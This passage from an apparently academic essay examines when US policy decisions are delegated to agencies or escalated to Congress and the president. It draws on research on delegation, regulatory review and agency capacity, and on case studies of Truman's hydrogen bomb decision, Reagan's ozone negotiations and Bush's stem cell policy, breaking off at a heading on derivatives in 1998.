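The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, is an example. The public was angry with Wall Street when the act passed, but in Lavertu's data almost nobody names banking as the most important problem in a typical year. The act left much of the detail to regulators. In a *New York Times* article that Lavertu cites, a financial lobbyist estimated that the act had settled no more than 25 per cent of the details. The Consumer Bankers Association stopped lobbying Congress well before the vote so that it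 could prepare for the arguments over the agencies' rules.

Lavertu explains the pattern with a theory by the political scientist Terry Moe. An interest group that wins a law today worries that later politicians will use any discretion the law leaves against the group. Future politics are harder to predict on issues the public is likely to keep following, so the group presses Congress to put the details in the law. On obscure issues, it can expect favorable decisions from the agency and has less reason to insist on details. Lavertu's conference abstract reports a similar pattern in agency design, with Congress tending to insulate agencies from political control in the areas people most often named as important problems.

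If this is right, attention after a law passes should matter more than attention before it. Lavertu compared the two using averages over three and six years. More attention afterwards went with less delegation on high-attention issues and more delegation on low-attention issues. Attention beforehand had no clear relationship with delegation in either group. This fits the idea that politicians insulate policies they expect to be salient, but the evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the legislators or lobbyists what they expected. The result is also less stable when Lavertu compares laws on the same issue, and is then statistically significant only if he leaves out defence and macroeconomics.

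Lavertu's account differs from the simplified model, in which the leader reacts to attention he already faces. It suggests that elected officials keep control of decisions on subjects that stay prominent for years, and that a brief surge of attention may produce a law but leave the detailed choices to an agency.

### From Congress to the president

In studies of Congress, "upward" means towards the legislature, which is not always towards the president. When Congress writes a detailed law on a salient issue, it takes choices away from the president as well as the agencies. Social welfare laws delegated only 12 per cent of their provisions, so a president who disliked a benefit formula usually had to persuade Congress to change it. High salience can therefore reduce what a president can decide personally.

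These studies also do not show who uses the discretion that Congress grants. Epstein and O'Halloran count authority that goes to the executive branch as a whole, so a power that the president exercises himself and one that he never hears about get the same score. They also count only laws that Congress passed, so their data omit any matter that a president leaves to an agency by paying no attention to it.

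Delegation is also harder for Congress to reverse. Congress needs a majority in each chamber to reclaim a delegated power by law, and the president may veto the bill. A president can often overrule an appointee in one conversation, so he risks less by delegating. He also chooses many of the people to whom he delegates, which should make *b* smaller for him than for a Congress that faces a president of the other party. For both reasons, he can leave more to agencies than Congress would. However, his staff can do much of the learning for him. If an aide reduces a technical question to three clear options, *c* falls, and the president can decide a matter that would otherwise take him weeks to understand.

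Bednar and Lewis (2023), in *Presidential Investment in the Administrative State*, argue that in most cases presidents don't put effort into giving an agency the leaders, staff and resources it needs, because voters notice policies and disasters but rarely reward a president for preventing a disaster. Bednar and Lewis therefore expect presidents to invest mainly in agencies that carry out their priorities, share their views or risk a failure that the public would notice.

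Bednar and Lewis measured how long George W. Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden took to nominate people to vacant posts that require Senate confirmation. At any given time, these presidents were 59 per cent more likely to nominate someone to a post concerned mainly with policy than to other posts, and about a third less likely to nominate someone to a post concerned mainly with management. They were also slower to nominate people to agencies whose political leanings differed from their own.

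The evidence about visible failure is more mixed. Bednar and Lewis used the skill of an agency's workforce as a sign of its risk of failure, and had workforce skill data only for the Trump and Biden presidencies. In their preferred analysis, a post in the least skilled agency was 78 per cent more likely to get a nominee at any given time than one in an average agency. In a version that did not separate posts by department, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

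Their 2020 survey of senior federal officials did not find the effect either. More than half of respondents thought the White House made little or no effort to ensure that their agency had what it needed, and about 21 per cent thought it made a good deal of effort. The answers were not clearly related to the agency's skills. The survey had a response rate of 9 per cent and covers only the last year of Trump's first term, so other presidents may behave differently. Even so, the idea that presidents look after agencies before those agencies fail has only weak support.

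Workforce skill is also an imperfect measure of the risk of a publicly visible failure. An unskilled agency may fail at an obscure task without anyone noticing, and even a highly skilled agency can fail very publicly. Testing the idea properly would require measuring how much attention a failure would attract.

Investing in an agency is different from making its decisions. A president who quickly appoints a capable head to a troubled agency may do so in order to leave decisions to the agency, as with the appointment that halved *b* in the model. The White House personnel office also handles much of the work of choosing nominees, so a fast nomination does not prove that the president was personally involved.

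Bednar and Lewis mention several cases in which attention came only after a failure. They say Obama largely neglected the Department of Veterans Affairs until a 2014 scandal over its health care. His administration also put more effort into creating the policy behind the Affordable Care Act, his health insurance law, than into making sure the responsible department could carry it out, and the launch of the new insurance marketplaces was disastrous. If these cases are typical, salience often brings a matter to a president after the choices that caused the trouble, when his options are worse.

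### Blame avoidance

The model assumes that a leader suffers equally from a bad result whoever made the decision. If he can pass some of the blame to an agency, high salience may be a reason to stay out. According to Lavertu, the theory that legislators delegate on prominent and divisive issues because taking a position is risky goes back to work by Morris Fiorina and Kent Weaver in the 1980s. Epstein and O'Halloran describe a related argument, that Congress prefers to leave rules to an agency when doing so passes on more blame than credit.

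Suppose that, in the complex matter, the public holds the leader responsible for only 40 per cent of the loss when he delegates. At *s* = 20, his loss from delegating is then 8 instead of 20, which is less than the 10 he would lose by learning about the matter and deciding it himself. He still takes the matter over if attention grows enough, but *s* now has to pass 25 instead of 10.

Salience can instead make a leader keener to delegate, but only if his loss from deciding also grows with attention. That is plausible when the public is divided, because any choice will anger a large group. Suppose that taking a side adds 0.6 × *s* to that loss. At *s* = 2 he loses 0.8 by delegating and 11.2 by learning and deciding. At *s* = 20 he loses 8 and 22 respectively, so the advantage of delegating grows from 10.4 to 14.

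Epstein and O'Halloran doubt that blame avoidance explains most delegation. If Congress delegated mainly to escape hard choices, they argue, it would not write such detailed laws on taxes, Social Security and the minimum wage. This is strong evidence against blame avoidance as a general explanation. But those laws often raised benefits or cut taxes, which politicians like to claim credit for, so they are weaker evidence about decisions that mostly impose losses.

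When Lavertu compared laws on the same high-attention issue, those that received more public attention before passage tended to delegate more, and laws that passed the House by narrow margins accounted for the effect. He concludes that legislators can delegate to avoid blame when conflict is great enough, but that conflict usually isn't that great and legislators are generally more inclined to limit delegation when the public is paying attention.

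Presidents probably find it harder than legislators to pass on blame. A member of Congress shares responsibility with 534 others, but the public usually blames the president when a crisis or scandal hits an agency, as Bednar and Lewis note. A president can more credibly deny responsibility for a decision the law does not let him make, such as an interest rate set by the Federal Reserve, than for one made by a cabinet secretary he could overrule.

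Leaders may delegate a decision because they respect expertise or because they want to avoid blame. The two can look identical, since a leader avoiding a difficult choice has good reason to claim to be leaving it to the experts. The motives are easiest to tell apart when an issue is salient, divisive and technically simple, because complexity can't be the reason for delegating it. On a complex issue, a leader who steps back when the public becomes more divided, while the technical problem stays the same, is more likely to be avoiding blame.

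## What staff and departments decide in the president's name

When a president leaves a policy to others, it usually still goes out in his name. Reporters write about the president's bill, order or regulation, although staff or departments have often written it. Researchers have used archives, personnel records and surveys to find out who decides what these documents say and how often officials carry them out.

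### Who works out the president's bills

Scholars of the presidency long assumed that the White House was steadily taking policy work away from the departments. The political scientist Terry Moe argued that the public expects presidents to control the whole government, but they control only part of it, so they move work to people who answer to them alone. If Moe is right, presidents should centralize policy work more over time.

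Rudalevige argues that presidents centralize only when it is worth the effort. He uses the same make-or-buy comparison that Epstein and O'Halloran applied to Congress. Whether White House staff or a department does the work, there are transaction costs, meaning the time and effort of getting it done and checking it. A president needs reliable information about what a proposal would do and who would support it. A department has experts and people who routinely draft bills, so it can provide information easily, but that information may favour the department's own interests. White House aides are loyal and understand the politics, but they often have to learn the subject first, and the president has to spend time managing them. Rudalevige calls the theory "contingent centralization" because the better source varies from issue to issue.

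The theory predicts that the White House will develop policy itself when an issue is new or the president is in a hurry, since a department may have nothing ready. The same goes for issues that cut across several departments, and for reorganizations, because few departments would propose to shrink themselves. It also predicts that a president who already has a large policy staff will use it more, and that he will rely more on the departments when his party controls Congress. Departments answer to Congress as well as to him, so he has more reason to suspect their advice under divided government.

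A president needs a department's experts more when a proposal is technical, but he also has more reason to fear that they will manipulate him. Rudalevige therefore expected mixed teams of White House and departmental staff to handle most such proposals.

To test the theory, he counted 2,796 messages that presidents sent to Congress from 1949 to 1996, containing 6,926 proposals. For each message in his sample, he judged whether the departments, the White House or a mixture of the two was mainly responsible for the final content. He then estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The best predictors of centralization were whether a policy was new, whether it cut across departments and whether it reorganized the government. Centralization was lower under unified government and for complex proposals. After accounting for these features, he found little evidence that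 centralization increased over time.

Four cases from his book show why no single feature is enough. Party control of Congress correctly predicts that a department would write Eisenhower's pension proposals in 1954, under unified government, and that the White House would design the space agency in 1958, under divided government. It fails to predict both of Clinton's cases. The White House wrote his health care plan under unified government, and the Labor Department wrote his retirement-account bill under divided government. The scope of a proposal can outweigh party control. The health plan would have reorganized an $800 billion industry, whereas the retirement bill tightened the policing of accounts that the Labor Department was already investigating.

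The study is less helpful on salience than on complexity. Rudalevige does not list public attention among the conditions, and new issues are often in the news, so some of the apparent effect of novelty may be due to attention.

A reviewer of Rudalevige's book complained that he broadens the theory of centralization until it disappears. The complaint is less serious because his version makes predictions that could have failed, such as the one about new issues. However, he tested only bills, and only up to 1996, so the White House may have taken over other kinds of work since.

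Rudalevige also found that proposals centralized in the White House were less likely to pass Congress, even after allowing for the president's popularity and the number of seats the president's party held. He suggests that White House staff consult less widely and bypass the usual contacts between departments and congressional committees. Presidents may also centralize the proposals that are hardest to pass, and Rudalevige's controls may not fully account for that difficulty.

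### Executive orders and presidential direction

Agencies also draft most executive orders. In *Presidential Brokering in the Regulatory State*, Nou (2025) infers from this that such orders may have purposes other than presidential control. An agency may want an order because the president's signature helps it win an argument with another agency.

Elena Kagan, a former deputy director of Clinton's White House Domestic Policy Council, made the best-known case that presidents do direct the agencies. In *Presidential Administration* (2001), she described directives as the president's most important technique for controlling agencies. According to Nou, Kagan thought executive orders were powerful because they take a legal form and draw public attention to an agency that fails to comply.

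Lawyers disagree about whether a president may overrule an agency head when a law gives the decision to that official. This dispute matters less in practice because agency heads usually follow the president on important matters.

Kagan's argument describes the White House better than it describes the president personally, because council staff may write the directives he signs. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review under Obama, said that "the White House itself is a 'they,' not an 'it'".

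### How the White House reviews regulations

Regulations attract presidents because they bind people much as laws do but need no vote in Congress. However, only an agency authorized by Congress can issue them, so the White House reviews what agencies write.

Nixon's budget office began reviewing some environmental, consumer and safety rules in 1971. In 1981, Reagan required executive agencies to submit their draft rules to the office, along with analyses of costs and benefits. Clinton limited the review to "significant" rules in 1993, and his order still governs the process.

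1. **Drafting.** The agency writes the rule and the supporting analysis. The whole process of making a rule often takes two years or more.
2. **Submission.** The agency sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which is part of the president's budget office. Reviewers there check it against the president's priorities and the principles of cost-benefit analysis.
3. **Circulation.** The review office sends the draft to other agencies and to other parts of the president's executive office, and they comment on it.
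4. **Conflict and appeal.** The agency and its critics negotiate. If they can't agree, someone more senior has to settle the matter.
5. **Issue.** The agency publishes the rule under its own legal authority.

The president can intervene at the fourth step if a dispute reaches him. The political scientists Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee, whom Nou quotes, write that "Presidents rarely intercede personally" and that they rely on the review office instead.

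The office also reviews drafts late, usually after the agency has made the main choices. John Graham, who ran the office under George W. Bush, said that attempts to reopen those choices are resisted, "sometimes fiercely and effectively". His office sent agencies letters suggesting new rules, but few rules resulted.

For the rules a president cares about most, White House staff get involved before the agency has a draft. The Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, which had about thirty staff each under Clinton, do much of this work. Cabinet members belong to both councils, but White House staff do the daily work. Nou, who once worked in the review office, calls this "presidential brokering". The staff collect options from the agency and other offices, debate them, and pass upward whatever they can't settle.

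In 2021 Joe Biden set out a formal version of this process for domestic policy. Committees of officials from the relevant agencies developed options, a committee of deputy secretaries settled what it could, and a committee of cabinet-level officials took the remaining disputes. An issue went to the president only after that, and only if necessary. Most brokering is less formal and happens in working groups, but disputes move upward in much the same way.

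A president can therefore affect a rule at the beginning, through a promise or an instruction, and at the end, by settling a dispute. He may not know what happens in between, but a promise can still strongly influence a regulation whose details he never sees. Bruce Reed, one of Clinton's domestic policy directors, said his staff treated campaign promises "as gospel" when they set priorities.

### A rule on disabled children

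Nou reconstructs one case from internal memos. In August 1996 Clinton signed a welfare law that required a stricter test for children's disability benefits. A Social Security Administration rule would determine how strict the test was, and the agency had ninety days to act. Clinton gave the Domestic Policy Council the lead role.

The council's director, Carol Rasco, put the rule second on a list of ten urgent items. Her staff set the schedule and decided which offices took part. Social Security officials had presented the choice as a matter of fair procedure. In a joint memo to Clinton, the council and the budget office presented it as a trade-off between saving money and protecting children's benefits. The memo contained five options. The table compares the two that the offices preferred with the stricter test that officials had assumed when the law passed. Its last column is calculated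 from the costs in the memo.

| Option | Children losing eligibility | Savings over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Test assumed when the law passed | 190,000 | $8.4 billion |
| Budget office's preference | 145,000 | $6.0 billion |
| Domestic Policy Council's preference | 100,000 | $4.2 billion |

Staff also influenced which options counted as legal. Social Security officials at first thought the law most likely required a strict test. After further discussion, White House staff told Clinton that the agency had more freedom than expected, although Congress would "undoubtedly" see a looser test as defeating its purpose.

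The final rule combined the two offices' preferences, which had differed over benefits for 45,000 children. The available record does not show whether Clinton chose it. The memo asked him to decide, but the surviving copy has only his advisers' signatures and no recorded decision. If he picked an option on paper or in conversation, he was at step 3. But the two offices may have compromised without him, since the prospect of taking a dispute to the president sometimes produces an agreement.

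Nou finds strong indications that Trump's White House has not followed this process in his second term. She cites a *New York Times* report that Trump proposed taking over Gaza in February 2025 without any working groups or estimates of the troops required. He centralized regulation further that same month by extending regulatory review to independent agencies and telling their heads to consult the White House policy councils regularly.

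### How far presidents control agencies' plans

In *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, Bednar (2025) used the same 2020 survey of senior federal officials as in his study of presidential investment with Lewis. The 492 respondents whose jobs involved making rules rated how much influence nine groups, including Congress, the courts and the regulated industries, had over which rules their agency planned. In executive agencies, the three groups rated most influential were political appointees, the president and White House, and the budget office with its review staff.

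This is good evidence that the president's side controls much of the agenda. It shows little about the president's own part, because the survey put "the President/White House" in a single category. An official who had received ten calls from council staff and none from the president would presumably have rated that category highly.

An earlier study by William West and Connor Raso suggests that the White House has much less influence. They surveyed the officials whom agencies listed as contacts for particular rules and found that only 7 per cent of the rules had started because of presidential influence, while 60 per cent were the agencies' own initiatives. Both Nou and Bednar caution that such officials may not know about conversations between the White House and the agency's leaders. The two studies also measured different things, since a president can influence an agency's plans by blocking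 or delaying rules that he did not start. The White House probably has a lot of influence over a few prominent rules and leaves most of the others alone. That would fit the claim that salient issues are decided at a higher level, though only as high as White House staff.

### Why officials may not carry out an order

A leader who learns about a matter and decides it himself still needs officials to carry out the decision. The simplified delegation model left this out by assuming that he gets exactly what he wants. Nou cites research by the political scientist Joshua Kennedy on how often agencies respond to executive orders. When an order named an agency and asked for a rule, the probability of a response was about 67 per cent. It was about 35 per cent when the order asked for a rule without naming an agency, and 8.5 per cent when it named an agency without asking for a rule. The 8.5 per cent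 figure is weak evidence of disobedience, because an agency can comply with many orders without writing a rule. The 67 per cent figure is stronger evidence, because it means that about a third of quite specific requests got no response.

Sometimes Congress or the courts, rather than the agency, block a president's policy. Obama ordered the closure of the Guantanamo Bay detention camp, but Congress refused to fund the closure. During Trump's first term, agencies lost 192 of 246 legal challenges to their policies (78 per cent). Nou suggests that the Trump White House's neglect of brokering may be part of the reason, although some of the policies may have been unlawful no matter how carefully staff prepared them.

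People inside the agency may also resist. Career officials may disagree with the president, and his own appointees may come to share the outlook of the agency or of the industry it regulates. Dismissing them can hurt him politically. Research by Kennedy and Rudalevige suggests that agencies with more legal independence respond less to executive orders, especially orders they had little part in drafting. An agency that helps write an order may therefore be more likely to comply, but it also gets a chance to weaken the order.

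Bednar thinks scholars have focused too much on resistance and too little on capacity, by which he means the expertise, experience and teamwork that officials need to make policy. Using more than 115 million federal personnel records and data on over 5,000 rulemakings from three presidencies, he found that agencies with low capacity were less likely to finish their rules, even after he accounted for presidential control and priorities. Greater presidential control made no meaningful difference to whether those agencies finished a rule.

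The result supports Bednar's view, because more control should have helped if resistance were the main problem in these agencies. But he also found that agencies with more capacity and more presidential control started more significant rules. If presidents avoid giving work to weak agencies, the rules those agencies attempt may be unusual, and perhaps unusually difficult. Finishing a rule is also only a first test of success, since a court can still strike it down.

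Control and capacity can also conflict. Bednar cites evidence that officials are more likely to leave, and less likely to develop their expertise, when they lose influence over policy. *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo 2020) uses a formal model to show how centralization could cause this. In the model, the president and an official can each work on a plan for a new policy. An effort of *e* produces a workable plan with probability *e* and reduces the payoff of the person making it by *e*². The president decides which plan to adopt, and prefers his own if it is workable.

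Suppose the president and the official both want the same new policy, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. If only the official can work on it, he chooses his effort *e* to maximize 0.5*e* − *e*², which gives an effort of 0.25. If the president can also work on it, through his staff, the official's plan matters only when the president's fails, and vice versa. Each therefore has less reason to try, and in equilibrium each chooses an effort of 0.2.

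| | President cannot make his own plan | President can make his own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Official's effort | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| President's effort | 0 | 0.20 |
| Chance of at least one workable plan | 25% | 36% |
| President's expected gain, after his own costs | 0.125 | 0.14 |

The official works a fifth less, although he and the president agree completely. The president still gains, because two attempts are more likely to succeed than one. Cameron and de Figueiredo conclude that the president gains from centralizing no matter what the official wants. That appears slightly too strong, because if the policy is worth 0.8 to each of them, the same calculation gives the president 0.32 when he can't make his own plan and about 0.31 when he can.

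An official who disagrees with the president may quit. In the model, carrying out a policy he dislikes is worse for him than watching someone else do it, and he leaves if this added burden outweighs what he can hope to achieve under a later president. Moderate officials have less to hope for and tend to leave, while those with strong views against the president stay and wait for a change of party. The departures mainly hurt the next president from the other party, who loses people who would have worked hard for him, so the current president has little reason to avoid causing them.

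The model assumes that someone always carries out the president's policy, so it does not explain why an order might fail. It also predicts that officials with the strongest opposing views are the most likely to stay, which fits poorly with some of the research that Cameron and de Figueiredo cite. In that research, departures rise after the presidency changes party, especially among senior officials whose views differ most from the new president's.

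## How technical questions have reached the president: four cases

Departments and White House staff settle most technical policy questions, but some reach the president. This escalation from agencies or staff to the head of government seems to follow six main routes.

1. Agencies reach a deadlock. When two cabinet departments disagree and neither can overrule the other, often only the president stands above both.
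2. An event shocks the government. After an attack, an accident or a rival's breakthrough, officials find it hard to defend carrying on as before, and the public expects the president to respond.
3. A technical question turns out to contain a conflict over morals or over who should bear a cost. Experts can estimate how many people a chemical will kill, but their training doesn't tell them how much industry should spend to prevent it.
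4. The law requires the president's consent. He may do no more than sign, but officials have to bring him the matter.
5. Leaders meet at a summit, and a technical point becomes the thing they have to agree on. The talks between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986 broke down over whether the United States could test missile defences outside the laboratory.
6. An outsider goes straight to the president. In October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs called on Franklin Roosevelt to deliver Albert Einstein's warning that atomic bombs might be possible.

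A matter can move up by several of these routes at once, as the hydrogen bomb did.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed American nuclear weapons, dealt with this question first. Its scientists had thought for years about a "Super", a bomb that would get most of its energy from fusing hydrogen. Harry Truman apparently first heard of it in early October 1949, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

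The Soviet Union's first atomic test, which Truman had announced on 23 September, brought the question to him. The physicist Edward Teller called for rapid development of a bomb 800 times as powerful as those used on Japan. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, pressed Truman directly for a crash programme.

The commission asked its scientific advisers for their view. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October, heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other officials, and advised against an all-out effort. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, also objected on moral grounds, calling the Super "a weapon which in practical effect is almost one of genocide" (reproduced by the Nuclear Museum).

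The Joint Chiefs complained that the scientists had no business suggesting strategy, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. They had a point, since Truman could not learn from physics whether the bomb would make the United States safer. But the Chiefs' main argument, that the Soviets would build one whatever the Americans did, was also a political guess. Each side was giving advice outside its expertise, so neither could claim that the matter was purely technical and should be left to its own specialists.

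The five commissioners split three to two against going ahead. In November they sent Truman a memorandum, with a covering letter from their chairman, David Lilienthal. Lilienthal (1949), in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, told him that the commission had not given copies to the secretaries of state or defence, and enclosed two spare copies in case he wanted to pass them on. The commission had referred the matter to Truman on its own initiative and left him to decide whom else to consult. It also had a legal reason to go to him, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 allowed weapons work only as far as the president expressly approved it.

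Truman formed a special committee of Atomic Energy Commission chairman David Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson. They jointly recommended that the commission find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, that the State and Defense departments review American strategy, and that the president announce the work publicly.

Dividing the decision in this way made the question much smaller, because Truman didn't have to decide whether to build an arsenal of hydrogen bombs. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategy review that followed, quotes the advisers' concern about whether a feasibility programme "prejudges the more fundamental decisions". It probably did, because if the test succeeded, a later president would have had to explain why he was giving up a weapon the country knew how to make.

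On 31 January 1950 the three men took their report to Truman. By the usual account, the meeting lasted about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, they said yes, and he told them to go ahead. He had given the matter more time than that, since he had had the commission's memorandum for almost three months. But History Today judges that he never had much doubt about the answer, although he complained that the military establishment was blitzing him into it.

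Truman then wrote to Lilienthal with the order to determine feasibility (Truman, 1950, *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*). This fits step 3 of the five-step scale, where a leader chooses, better than step 2, where he signs what others have settled. Truman changed almost nothing of substance in the committee's proposal, but he could have refused it and had respectable support. Lilienthal had signed the report reluctantly and spoke against it in the room, and a majority of the commission and every scientific adviser at the October meeting had opposed a crash programme.

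Truman left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department, and the design to scientists. Within six weeks he was setting the pace himself. According to The New York Review of Books, he issued a secret order in early March for an all-out effort. The question came up again later, in Foster's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*. Foster, then acting secretary of defence, cited Truman's letter on who was to set the pace, then argued that new technical developments were so significant that the special committee should re-examine the effort. A president who delegates the details of a fast-moving technology may still have to deal with them later.

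Public attention explains only part of this escalation. The Soviet bomb was front-page news, but the argument over the Super was almost entirely secret, apart from a senator's indiscretion on television in November. By the time a long article about the weapon appeared on 18 January, Truman's committee had been at work for two months. Coverage of the choice may have hurried him, but it can't have brought the choice to him.

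### Reagan and the ozone negotiations

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and solvents. In the 1970s scientists began to suspect that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned them in most aerosol sprays in 1978, and from 1983 American diplomats took part in talks on an international agreement.

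The State Department set the American negotiating position in November 1986. It sought a freeze on the chemicals, followed by cuts of perhaps as much as 95 per cent, subject to regular scientific reviews. The Domestic Policy Council, the committee where the cabinet discussed domestic issues, later told Reagan that only "some agencies at various staff levels" had approved this position.

By spring 1987 a treaty text was taking shape, and departments that had paid little attention saw what it might cost. According to the papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *05/20/1987 (2:00pm) Domestic Policy Council Meeting re Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), several cabinet agencies asked for a review. According to the same papers, the government could not wait because an environmental group had sued the EPA, and a court had ordered the agency to publish a proposed decision on further domestic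 controls by 1 December. Without a treaty, American companies might have faced limits that their foreign competitors did not.

Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opponents of a strong treaty. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, lists officials from Commerce, Agriculture and the president's budget and science offices on his side. The chief American negotiator, Benedick (1987), reported in a State Department briefing, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, that the Domestic Policy Council's 20 May meeting had failed to resolve "deep agency divisions".

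Secretary of State George Shultz then threatened to appeal to the president. In a letter to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the council, Shultz (1987) proposed to keep negotiating on the existing terms. If council members had compelling objections, he wanted Meese to join him and EPA head Lee Thomas in taking the matter to Reagan without delay. In his reply, published by the National Security Archive, Meese promised that working groups would prepare the issue for Reagan after another council meeting on 11 June. The two camps disagreed about the treaty and how fast to move, but both expected Reagan to decide.

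Meanwhile, the president's Council of Economic Advisers had used the EPA's risk estimates to calculate that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans then alive or born by 2075. It estimated the benefits at roughly a hundred times the cost, which it put at no more than $13 billion. A further cut of 30 per cent would prevent another 78,700 deaths, a benefit it valued at $106 billion. The council assumed that people would not change their behaviour to avoid the sun and that doctors would not find better treatments. According to the National Security Archive, the economists had started out sceptical of regulation, which probably made their support more persuasive to others in the cabinet.

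The memo that Reagan received contained almost none of this arithmetic. The Domestic Policy Council gave him one paragraph on costs and benefits, with no death tolls or dollar figures, and put ten questions to him. The council was unanimous on five of them, including the freeze. On each of the other five, it offered two or three options and listed the agencies that supported each option.

| Disputed question | What Reagan chose | Agencies that backed his choice |
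|---|---|---|
| When the treaty should take effect | When the American delegation judged that enough producing and consuming countries had joined, rather than by a fixed formula | 5 of 10 |
| Credit for the 1978 aerosol ban | Do not ask for it | 6 of 9 |
| First cut, of 20% | Automatic, unless two-thirds of the parties vote to reverse it | 7 of 11, plus 2 that wanted to exempt one chemical |
| Second cut, of 30% | Automatic, on the same terms | 2 of 11 |
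| Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty | Seek them | 8 of 9 |

On the second cut, only the State Department and the EPA backed the option Reagan chose. Six agencies wanted the same cut to happen only if a majority of the parties voted for it after a scientific review, and three wanted no scheduled cut. The difference between the first two options could decide whether the cut happened. Suppose thirty countries have one vote each, and twelve want the cut while eighteen oppose it. The cut goes ahead under Reagan's option, because stopping it takes twenty votes, but fails under the six agencies' option, because approving it takes sixteen.

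The council met with Reagan on 18 June. *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (White House, 1987) records that the meeting lasted 52 minutes and came straight after he spent four minutes with his chief of staff and the cabinet secretary. That evening, Reagan wrote in his private diary that he had to decide what to seek and "Right now I dont have the answers" (*Diary Entry*, 1987). A stamp and a handwritten date on the memo show that he saw it on 24 June. He initialled one option under every question, although the official log for that day has no entry about ozone.

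Reagan's reasons are less clear, and the National Security Archive calls the six days between the meeting and the initials "something of a mystery". Benedick credited Shultz's private interventions. Roll Call's *On environment, Shultz diverged from current GOP* (2021) reports that Shultz described the treaty to Reagan as an insurance policy, which turns a dispute about atmospheric chemistry into a familiar choice. Lee Thomas told Time that Reagan was supportive of environmental issues, especially once it was clear that business backed the treaty. Any of these explanations could be right, and the initials are consistent with all of them.

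Reagan was clearly at step 3 on the five disputed questions and at step 2 on the five unanimous ones, although he dealt with all ten in the same memo. He overruled most of the council on the second cut, but the position he chose was close to the one American negotiators had already been pursuing. His intervention protected the specialists' policy from other members of his cabinet. The National Security Archive's commentary slightly overstates his break with the Interior Department by describing him as rejecting every option it supported, because he chose an option it supported on trade.

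Specialists kept much of the decision. Scientists and negotiators had drawn up the list of chemicals, and the freeze was already settled when it reached the president. He chose the option that let the delegation judge when the treaty should take effect. The White House (1987) sent formal instructions to cabinet members the next day.

Public attention was probably not the main cause here either. The Iran-Contra hearings, on secret arms sales to Iran, dominated the news in June, and the administration chose not to publicize Reagan's decision. But Congress was paying attention, and the Senate had passed a resolution calling for a strong treaty with an automatic 50 per cent cut.

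### Bush and stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can develop into almost any tissue in the body, but extracting them destroys the embryo. The National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, was the first to deal with whether to fund research on them. Congress had banned federal money for research that destroyed embryos. Officials under Clinton concluded that the ban did not cover work on cells that others had already extracted with private money, and in August 2000 the institutes issued guidelines for funding it. George W. Bush took office five months later, before any grants had gone out, and his administration began reviewing the guidelines.

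This question reached the president because of a moral conflict. Biologists could not settle whether the government should support research that depended on destroying embryos, and patients' groups and religious groups both wanted an answer from him. No law required the president's signature, and the secretary of health could have announced a policy in his own name. There was no sudden shock, and the agencies were not deadlocked as they had been over ozone.

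Bush's main options were to fund research under the Clinton guidelines, fund none, or fund only research on stem cell lines that already existed. A line is a colony of cells, descended from one embryo, that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Bush chose the third option on 9 August 2001. According to Commentary's *Stem Cells and the President* (2008), he argued that the life-or-death decision had already been made for the embryos those lines came from, and he would not use public money to encourage more such decisions.

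The fullest inside account is the *Commentary* article by Jay Lefkowitz, the official mainly responsible for advising Bush on stem cells. First Things' *An Insider's Report of the Big Bush Stem Cell Funding Decision* (2007) quotes him as saying that several scientists told Bush plainly that the cells' medical value was still unproved. Some therefore thought a few cell lines would be enough to find out whether the field had potential. This advice made the compromise look scientifically as well as ethically workable.

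The compromise also depended on how many usable lines existed. Bush told the public there were more than sixty, but researchers eventually obtained only about twenty. He could follow the moral argument without training in biology, but he had no way to check whether sixty usable lines existed. With only about twenty, the third option was much closer to the second than it had looked when he chose it.

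Bush spent more time on his stem cell decision than Truman or Reagan spent on theirs, though nobody seems to have published a total in hours. He claims in his memoir that he knew very little at first and decided after six months of research, according to The Aquila Report's *Former President Bush Believes History Will Vindicate Stem Cell Decision*. The White House leaked stories that summer that he was taking a crash course. Rosen (2003), in *Who's Afraid of Leon Kass?*, saw political spin in these stories but believed a witness who described Bush as torn.

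Some of this testimony is open to doubt. The Gospel Coalition quotes Lefkowitz as saying that political calculation played a part in every other contentious issue he handled, but not in this one. That is hard to reconcile with the leaks. ThinkProgress' *Aldous Huxley’s ‘Brave New World’ Convinced Bush To Ban Embryonic Stem Cell* presents Lefkowitz's reading aloud from the novel as the turning point, but one dramatic moment recalled by an adviser is weak evidence of what changed a president's mind over six months. The headline is also wrong, because Bush limited federal funding for the research but did not ban it.

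Even so, the accounts agree that Bush himself made the choice, which puts him at least at step 3. If he devised the cut-off date, or told his staff to find something between full funding and none, he was at step 4. Finding out whether he did either would require the options memos and drafts from the summer of 2001.

Bush decided one question about funding and left most of the surrounding policy unchanged. Philbrick notes in *President George W. Bush's Announcement on Stem Cells, 9 August 2001* that he left the research grants to the National Institutes of Health and created a council to oversee the field. According to the Los Angeles Times' *His Stem-Cell Moderation Hurts Bush*, he neither banned privately funded research nor regulated fertility clinics, which also destroy embryos.

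Of the three escalated cases, this one fits the salience claim best, because the public and media were paying close attention before he decided. But some of that attention came from the White House's own leaks.

### Derivatives in 1998

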